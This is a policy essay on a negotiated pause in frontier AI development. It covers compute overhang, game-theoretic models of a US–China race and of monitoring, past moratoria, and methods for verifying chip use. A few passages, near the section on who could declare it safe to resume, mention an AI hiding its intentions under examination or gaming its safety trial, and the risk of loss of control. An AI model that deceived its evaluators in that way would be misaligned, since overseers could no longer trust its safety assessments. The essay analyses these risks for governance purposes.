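Normally, a company trains a somewhat larger model each time it gets more chips, and learns from that model's failures before training the next. After a long pause, it could use all the chips that had accumulated in its first new training run and skip the models in between. This accumulated compute and know-how is called an overhang. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warned that it could make capabilities jump "almost overnight". (He is not the Peter Barnett who helped to draft the treaty.)

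Tom Davidson estimates how big the jump might be under Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). The plan holds back software progress from about 2030, but the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without the extra chips, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day.

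Know-how would also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms and governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. Many more companies and countries would own enough chips to try to build superintelligence. Davidson thinks this would destabilise the pause, because a government that suspected a rival of preparing a week-long sprint to superintelligence would be tempted to start its own first.

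How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Someone who is 99% sure that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone has little to lose if the explosion happens a hundred times faster. Someone else might put the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion. On that view, Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to prevent.

According to Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Curt Tigges has also raised the overhang problem. The AI Futures Project's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side stands ready to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that this would work. An intelligence explosion that takes days leaves hardly any time to detect cheating and respond, and a government might decide not to respond at all. Nuclear deterrence works because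 each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas Plan A needs each side to attack if the deal fails, even though it will lose its own data centres too. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That might make the threat credible, but a plan meant to keep AI under control would then leave a decision about war to AI.

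The harm from a pause depends on how rapid progress that starts later compares with slower progress that starts now. The overhang does not measure this harm, because many of the same chips would exist on the same date without a pause, and developers would already have used them to build more capable models.

### A worked example

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) makes that comparison with a mathematical model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and, without a pause, takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it for research.

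A 24-month pause gives compute time to double four times, so the leader resumes with 2⁴ = 16 times as much. Gan assumes that the speed of research at a given level of capability rises with the square root of compute. Research therefore restarts about four times as fast, and the climb takes 6.5 months instead of 18. The leader finishes 30.5 months after the start of the pause, compared with 18 if it had never stopped, so the overhang has cancelled almost half of the two-year delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes research five times as fast. At that rate, research would restart about seven times as fast, and the overhang would cancel more of the delay.

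Safety research, by contrast, reduces the danger. In the model, a year of it at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36, and two years would multiply it by about 0.13 (0.36 × 0.36). During a pause the leader also moves its idle research compute into safety work, so it learns more than twice as fast and the hazard falls further. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise in capability, so most of it is still to come when the pause ends, and the new knowledge reduces it.

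The model gives these probabilities of a catastrophic failure or loss of control:

| What the countries do | If the first to finish ends the danger from both | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | Not given |

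The middle column assumes that whichever country finishes first also makes the other's AI harmless, perhaps by intervening to stop it. In the last column nobody intervenes, and the follower finishes its own AI. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. Under these assumptions, a two-year pause lowers the figure from 99% for a race to 79%, so it still helps, but far less than the fall from 80% to 7% suggests.

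The follower's knowledge of safety can matter as much as the pause. If both countries finish and the follower learns at the leader's normal rate, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone falls from 94% to 62%. If the follower instead keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47%. So a government that expects its rival to eventually finish has a strong reason to share its safety research.

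Gan presents these figures as a scenario and does not claim to estimate the real risk. The 18-month climb and the 75% risk from the leader's development alone come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The 0.36 also rests on that group's judgement, because Gan chose the rate of learning so that a year's pause would cut the 75% to 40%, the level the group thinks strict safety rules could achieve. The model assumes that safety research works, so its results are not evidence that it does. If a year of research reduced the later hazard by only a tenth, the same formula would lower the risk from 75% to about 72%. The results also depend on the speed of the climb. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, a two-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 26%, not 7%.

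The growth in compute is another assumption. The amount of computing that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, better chips alone would take ten years to produce a sixteenfold increase. To reach that increase in two years, companies would have to keep buying enormous numbers of chips, and a company that cannot train new models has less reason to buy them. Customers' demand for existing models might still justify buying many chips. Gan acknowledges that a slowdown could change investment, but leaves this out of the model.

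The model also leaves out the main reason to fear an overhang, which is that rapid gains in capability may be dangerous in themselves. It includes two kinds of hazard. One comes from having an AI system of a given capability in use, and accumulates each month. The other comes from training a stronger system, and depends on how much capability the developer gains, however long that takes. In the model, faster progress therefore adds risk only by leaving less time for safety research, and it slightly lowers risk by shortening the time dangerous systems are in use.

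After a two-year pause, the more dangerous half of the climb takes about six weeks instead of three months. Critics such as Davidson fear that people would be worse at noticing and correcting a failure in six weeks than in three months. If they are right, Gan's figures are too favourable to long pauses. Growing compute also lets one country catch up in secret more quickly, which in Gan's model limits how long rivals would keep to an agreement.

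### Who could say that it is safe to resume

Hahn asks how well people would have to understand the inner workings of AI systems before a pause could end, what institutions would be needed, and who would verify it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has questioned the Statement on Superintelligence by asking how anyone can prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it.

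If developers must prove a new system safe before they can resume, they probably cannot do it. Matthew Barnett notes that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models, he does not think developers could produce such a proof within six months, and he doubts they could within decades.

But governments rarely require proof of safety. They approve new drugs after a series of trials, each larger than the last, and accept that some risk remains. A condition for resuming development could similarly be that the next model, slightly stronger than the last, is safe enough to train. The comparison is imperfect because a drug cannot try to pass its trial, as a model might, and a bad drug harms a limited number of people. Still, Ball's question only rules out approving superintelligence in a single decision, not approving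 the next small step towards it.

The condition for resuming development can fail in two ways. If it is too lax, or a government badly wants it to be met, development resumes before the danger has been reduced. If it is too strict, development never resumes. Whoever sets the condition has to choose which error to risk, and governments may well choose differently.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how national regulators would control companies but giving no procedure for governments to settle disagreements about what to forbid. Each government would have the power to cripple the other's economy, so both would want to know how to resolve a dispute without doing so. Domestic politics could make agreement harder, since ending a pause might become a partisan issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

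### Never built, or never resumed

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Davidson compares AI to a fire outside a city and adds in a footnote that it "must pass through the city eventually". Anyone who thinks superintelligence should never exist will feel that treating it as inevitable concedes the main question before negotiations begin.

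By 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, as Matthew Barnett records. That year, some campaigners for an immediate halt complained that their demand looked extreme whenever others in the field offered an acceptable way to continue development.

A fixed-term pause lapses unless its supporters win the argument again, while a prohibition stays in place until those who want to resume development win it. A simple ban also sets a limit that is easy to remember, such as "nothing stronger than today's best model", while a cap that rises every year requires repeated bargaining. But even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, allows for lifting the ban one day. That a pause concedes too much is therefore a strong objection to a fixed-term pause,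 but a weak one to a pause that ends only when a demanding condition is met.

Matthew Barnett fears the opposite, that a demanding condition would make a pause permanent. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He thinks strict regulation is partly why American nuclear power capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Or they might keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out.

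An overhang could make governments more likely to extend a pause, because the longer it lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends. Matthew Barnett argues that each extra year of safety research achieves less, while the drawbacks of delay may grow. Training would also keep getting cheaper. In 2023, 10²⁴ operations cost about $1 million, and he thinks that much computation might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. He concludes that keeping such a cheap technology from everyone for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, whose effects on society might outlast the pause.

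Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports Plan A but shares some of this fear. He thinks suppressing technology can trap a civilisation in "a morass of pessimism, paranoia, and zero-sum thinking".

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* seems to justify almost any delay. Matthew Barnett replies that this argument assumes the civilisation that eventually emerges will be as good as the one people could build now. If human values are as fragile as many who fear AI believe, a very long wait could corrupt them too.

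This is a good argument against waiting a million years, but it has little relevance to a five-year pause. The argument about enforcement also gives a reason to doubt that a pause would be permanent. If a ban gets harder to enforce each year, it will probably fail at some point, perhaps when the world has far more compute. Unless governments build a police state, I think a long pause is more likely to collapse than to last forever, and an overhang would do the most harm in a collapse. No government has yet imposed even a short pause on frontier development, which is further evidence against a permanent one.

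### Chip limits, staged restarts and repeated pauses

The most direct way to reduce the overhang is to limit the growth of compute as well. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. If compute stood still during Gan's two-year pause, research would restart at its old speed instead of four times as fast.

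Davidson tentatively prefers a version of this to Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Davidson's main argument is that governments could change course later. If they regret limiting chips, they can build more, but they would find it very hard to destroy expensive data centres that already exist. One drawback is that adding compute is probably a safer way to reach the same capability, because developers can use large models that reason in readable words, while smaller, more efficient models may reason in a form that people cannot read. Another is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

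Limits on chips would eventually stop working too. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. From that trend, Matthew Barnett calculates that even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, progress might bring it back down within about a decade. His estimate assumes that chip technology keeps improving at its old pace, which is doubtful if governments close the factories.

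Governments could also restart in stages. The first new training run might use only slightly more compute than the last one before the pause, with a safety review before each further increase. This would prevent a sudden jump and meet Hahn's demand for stated conditions. But it works only if the agreement stays in force after the pause ends, because otherwise nobody could enforce the stages. A limit on chips, by contrast, would have kept the overhang small even if the agreement later collapsed.

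There could be more than one pause. An early one could create inspection systems and a precedent for a later one, when AI would be more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. But if the first pause achieves nothing the public can see, it could use up the political support needed for a second. An early pause therefore needs modest aims that people can check, such as a working inspection system.

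### Three moratoria that ended

Past moratoria are a limited test of these replies because none involved a technology whose capacity doubled every six months, or anything like the money now invested in AI.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger of each experiment. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The American National Institutes of Health issued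 similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

The experiments resumed once scientists had a system for matching precautions to risks, even though nobody had proved the work safe. This is the best precedent for a staged restart, and it suggests that a pause can end without the proof that would answer Ball's question. But biologists could learn from small experiments in sealed laboratories, and it is less clear that developers could contain a highly capable AI well enough to learn from its failures.

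The nuclear test moratorium was followed by a surge in testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but had no treaty or inspections to hold them to it. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The negotiators were still divided over inspections when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

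When nuclear testing resumed, the governments had neither agreed on how to check compliance with a ban nor set conditions for ending the moratorium, and the Soviet Union had prepared a large series of tests. This is the closest precedent for an overhang. Matthew Barnett lists the moratorium among those that became indefinite bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But that treaty came only after a burst of testing, which he passes over. The case also gives some support to repeated pauses, since the second attempt succeeded, partly because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

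In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. During the pause, its advisers studied the risks and benefits and recommended a system of review. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which experts would review each such project before it was funded.

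This restart had stated criteria and reviewers to apply them, but there was still no agreement on whether the research was worth the risk. Critics soon complained that the reviewers deliberated in secret. The pause applied only to federal funding, so it could not stop laboratories abroad or those with private money. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy.

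## Why companies and countries will not stop alone

When the American government stopped funding gain-of-function research in 2014, laboratories abroad could carry on. An AI company or country that paused alone would have the same problem with far more at stake, because its rivals could overtake it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave this as their reason for wanting government help, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it a prisoner's dilemma. That may be the wrong name, because some situations look like a prisoner's dilemma but are much easier to escape.

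### The race as a prisoners' dilemma

In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two parties does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Gan, whose model of a leading and a following country also produced the estimates of overhang in the previous section, gives the race this form. Each country either pauses or advances. The numbers show what each outcome is worth, first to the leader and then to the follower:

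| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If its rival advances, it gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A country does better by advancing in both cases, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each if both had paused.

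Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of getting 3, so its expected payoff after subtracting 0.2 is 2.5. A country that advances alone has an 80% chance of getting 5, so its expected payoff after subtracting 0.8 is 3.2.

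These values are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The dilemma depends only on the order of the four outcomes, but the exact numbers matter once the countries have to pay for inspections.

### When each side would rather stop

If one country advancing alone is as dangerous as both advancing, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, breaking out is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. Pausing together is worth 2.5, so neither country gains by cheating a partner that complies. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk from a lone breakout passes 34%.

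Two countries that both want to stop might still race out of fear of each other. Waiting while the rival advances is now worth only 0.4, against 1.0 for racing, so a country should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. In this game, reassurance is enough for both to pause, and the common knowledge that Schulman hoped the July statement would create might provide much of it. Reassurance is not enough in a prisoners' dilemma, because a country that is certain its rival will pause still gains by cheating, so it also needs a reason to expect that cheating will go badly.

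Whether countries race depends as much on the value of controlling superintelligence as on the danger. If control were worth less than 2 in Gan's example, instead of 4, each country would do better to pause even while the other advanced, and nobody would need a treaty. Control is worth little to a government whose superintelligence does not obey it, so a government that expects alignment to fail has much less reason to race. This incentive depends on what governments believe, and both must expect alignment to fail. If one thinks it can race ahead safely, the other cannot rely on it to pause.

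*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no rational government would pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Rivals in a prisoners' dilemma can often cooperate if they expect to meet many more times, because a cheat loses the benefits of later cooperation. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain permanent control, leaving no later round in which to punish it. The essay adds that nobody can estimate the chance of secret cheating, so a government should choose the action it would regret least in the worst case. The worst case is permanent subordination for a country that pauses, and sanctions or a military strike for one that cheats.

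That comparison leaves out the regret of winning a race and then losing control of the AI. A commenter pointed out that if this would happen, a country that cheats also loses, so it has no temptation to cheat. The author accepted that winning would then be a gamble, but worried that a pause favours whoever is most reckless. That worry is reasonable, because a single government that dismisses the danger can turn an assurance game back into a race.

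A government can change the payoffs for companies in its country by fining them or revoking their licences, but no authority can fine both the United States and China. If two companies had the payoffs in Gan's table, a penalty that lowered the payoff from breaking out by more than 0.7 would make breaking out worse than pausing. This explains why company heads who say they cannot stop alone ask for a law that binds everyone.

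### The dispute over stopping alone

Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks people who treat every proposal for a joint pause as a call for America to stop while China races ahead. But some campaigners do want companies to stop whatever their rivals do, and in autumn 2026 Alexander attacked their position in "Against SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and safety-minded employees must quit, including those who work on alignment. Alexander objects that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

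Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback is for the most careful companies to stay ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. A campaign that persuades the careful companies to stop and their careful employees to leave would destroy that fallback. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the essay but accepts that many of the possible good outcomes don't involve a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is less convinced that resignations and public warnings would do harm if there is no pause. He suspects that reasonable versions would help, though he isn't sure.

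Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback is in practice the same as racing, because every company can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore build superintelligence first. Alexander's answer, which appears in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), is that if governments will not agree to a mutual pause, he would like the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves. If that fails too, he does not think the better side should surrender, just as he considers war evil but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace instead compares joining the race to some citizens of Mexico raising an army to overthrow the government before a drug cartel can, and promising to restore democracy afterwards. The government would presumably want to arrest those citizens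 as well as the cartel.

The two comparisons differ in how much danger the well-meaning side adds. A careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, which Ukraine's army does not threaten to do. In Gan's payoffs, the risk is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do, and a country whose rival is racing does better to join in. If joining raised the risk above about 53%, the country would do better to stay out, even though its rival would then take control. Alexander could add that a careful winner is safer than a careless one, which Gan's payoffs do not reflect.

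Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop. Because it acts alone, it can define the pause to suit its own teams and leave a common definition for later talks with other companies and countries.

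Alexander's objection mostly doesn't apply to this version, because the careful company gives up some time but stays in the race. Rivals could be reassured by a visible stop and follow the leader if they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop as long as the others do. In a prisoners' dilemma, where each gains by continuing whatever the others do, they would use the time to catch up. A short pause might show which situation they are in.

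Irving also disputes the common assumption that it is easier to get a company to promise to stop if others do than to get it to stop alone. A company that makes such a promise must later judge from ambiguous evidence, and from reasoning about its rivals' incentives, whether they have really stopped, and companies tend not to act on evidence of that kind. Anthropic's conditional offer of June 2026, which required nothing of the company at the time, supports Irving.

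The AI Futures Project takes a similar approach in advising the United States to pause first and then negotiate with China. Lifland says the pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. Under the proposal, the United States would resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last long, but wrote that "we should try". This partly clarifies his position on a joint pause, which his November essay had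 left unclear. He thinks it is more realistic to slow development globally through regulation in democracies, measures that hold China back, and a few negotiated limits.

Amodei does believe that one company's example can change what others do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. This kind of influence is also easier to imagine for a practice that attracts staff than for a long pause, which would give rivals the lead.

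### How long a leader could stop

Irving's and Lifland's plans both require a lead big enough to stop for a while and see what happens. In Gan's model, a leader that is six months ahead can halt for about 12 months before the follower catches up. The halt can last longer than the lead because the follower slows down. It does some research of its own, but most of its progress comes from diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done, and once the leader halts there is less and less left to learn.

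In a simplified version, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed and the gap between the countries starts at 100 points. At first the follower gains about 16.6 points a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month, so it adds fewer points as the gap narrows. After six months 31 points remain, and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed, so the rest takes another six months. In general, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, here about 3.9.

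Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find that diffusion must provide about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower would catch up in six months if it kept pace entirely through its own research, and in 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader. How long the leader can pause alone without losing its lead therefore depends on how much the follower relies on it, which outsiders can hardly observe. Better security at the leader's laboratories would help, since halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months.

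A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the model, it stays ahead as long as it uses about 0.85% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. By the end, however, its lead is almost gone and it has no time left to respond to anything.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. Gan tests a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, under which researchers must work with a model that is some months old. If only the leader's AI is considered, the rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, it raises the risk to the world from 80% to 87%, because most of the delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up then. This increase depends on Gan's assumption that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the rule lowers the risk slightly, from 99% to 97%.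 If the assumption holds, keeping research to 5% of compute throughout and giving 25% to safety cuts the risk from 80% to 41%.

### When a mutual pause would hold

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can remove the temptation. Suppose complying is worth 2.5 to each country, and cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheat if the other country discovers it too late. If the other country discovers it in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in a race, worth 1.0 to each. With a 32% chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a country does better by complying if the chance is any higher.

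Inspectors must discover a secret programme within the response window. For a breakout by the follower, Gan takes this window to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors would make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must therefore be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With a six-month window, *m* must be twice as high.

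Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, which comes to 0.86 at the start of the pause. Pausing together raises each country's payoff by 1.5 compared with racing, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers it by more than 1.5, and *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. Even at that maximum, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than pausing together raises it.

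This calculation covers a single round, so it avoids the objection that there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. Each country is deterred from cheating by the threat that the other will restart development. That threat is credible only if the other country would do better by racing than by waiting, as it would in Gan's table. But even when all these conditions hold, two countries that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, and the race will continue.

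A 32% chance of discovery also means that 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. This is fine if governments calculate exactly as Gan assumes, but a government might want more protection against a rival that miscalculates. A 90% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months would require six times as much monitoring, at a cost to each country of 5.2, compared with a total benefit from cooperating of only 1.5.

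### Why time works against an agreement

During the pause the visible gap between the countries stays the same, but compute keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and reaches the paused leader sooner. The response window shrinks, and the monitoring has to become stronger and more expensive:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
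|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24, when its value falls below 1.0, the value of racing. The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After two years the countries could still deter a breakout, but they would do better to race than to keep up that deterrence.

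If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation can last until at least month 31.8. The calculation ends there because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a country that cheated after that would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start at all. A country that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. If the countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable, which would extend the limit to month 25.5.

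Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, is more than three times as long as Gan's main result allows, but compute grows more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's model. In Gan's model, compute grows about ninefold by month 18.9. Under Plan A, it grows a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, and at that rate a ninefold increase would take about 40 months. This rough estimate is still well short of five years.

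Gan also assumes that a cheating country can run its entire research programme in secret. Under Plan A, it would have only the chips that inspectors missed, about 1.5% of the total. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with those. If that is right, the other country would have far longer to respond than in Gan's analysis. But Plan A would also bring the two countries level. When neither is ahead, a country that cheats takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a cheat needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed to gain a decisive advantage, but never begins if it needs only six. Whether Plan A's pause could last therefore depends mainly on how many chips its inspectors would miss and how large a lead would be decisive.

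The result also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is, and greater danger does not always make cooperation easier. The payoffs assume that a race carries a 40% risk, but Gan's full model gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, but cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the leader's full-speed development carries a risk of only 25%, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring.

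A breakout is also useful only if a country can exploit a temporary lead, for instance by coercing its rival before the rival recovers. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first if it restarts on schedule, because its research is much faster. Governments that care only about who finishes first would therefore have less to fear from a breakout by the follower than it would seem from Gan's numbers.

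Of these assumptions, a treaty could most directly change the growth of compute. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the countries agreed to stop adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the response window would not shrink. Limits on chips, which some people favour as a way to reduce the overhang, would therefore also make the pause easier to sustain.

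## How compliance could be checked

Gan's calculation treats monitoring as a single number, the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. Real inspectors would have to gather several kinds of evidence, because a government could break an agreement in more than one way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four claims that inspectors would need to confirm:

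- the work that a data centre's owner declares really took place as described;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large data centre is missing from the declarations.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, so a verification system is only as effective as its weakest check. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the government would hide a data centre and face a 20% chance of being caught, even if checks on declarations improved.

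### Chips

AI development also uses electricity, data and algorithms, but Baker and colleagues think chips are easier to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also advises governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

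New chips are the easiest to follow. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers provide the special memory and the extreme-ultraviolet printing machines that the factories need. Inspectors with a factory's production and sales records could compare the number of chips it made with the number that later appeared in registered data centres. A gap would show that chips were missing, though not where they had gone. The records would reveal sales volumes and customers' names, which are commercial secrets but would not help anyone build a model. Companies already keep these records but have no agreement to share them. Barnett does not expect chip production to become less concentrated soon unless governments let the printing machines spread, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

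Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, particularly if smugglers have moved them. The simplest method is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, since it requires no new technology. Inspections would reveal the location and size of each site, which Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than what runs there. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

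A government may still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power supplies and purchase records could partly replace a visit. These methods would work better for huge sites than for small ones, and none would show what the chips were doing.

A chip could also confirm its location remotely. A server in a known place would send it a message, and the chip would reply with a digital signature that only it could produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must come from a chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers could narrow the area further. The check would detect a chip that had moved to another country while revealing only its approximate location.

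This method depends on keeping the secret key that creates the signature safe inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart think that would probably require better security than chips had in 2024, and either new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. Barnett wants governments to require location checks in the next generation of chips and to make sure owners cannot turn them off. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on records and visits.

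### Training runs

Finding a chip does not show what it is computing. The general solution in both reports is compute accounting. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips did and for how long, and inspectors check that the declared work is genuine and leaves too little spare capacity for a forbidden run.

A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety if everyone obeys it, but verifying it requires more accurate accounts. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training Grok 4 would occupy the whole site for almost five months, so inspectors could detect it even from rough accounts. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or just under 1% of one month's capacity. Inspectors would need accounts accurate to better than 1% to rule it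 out.

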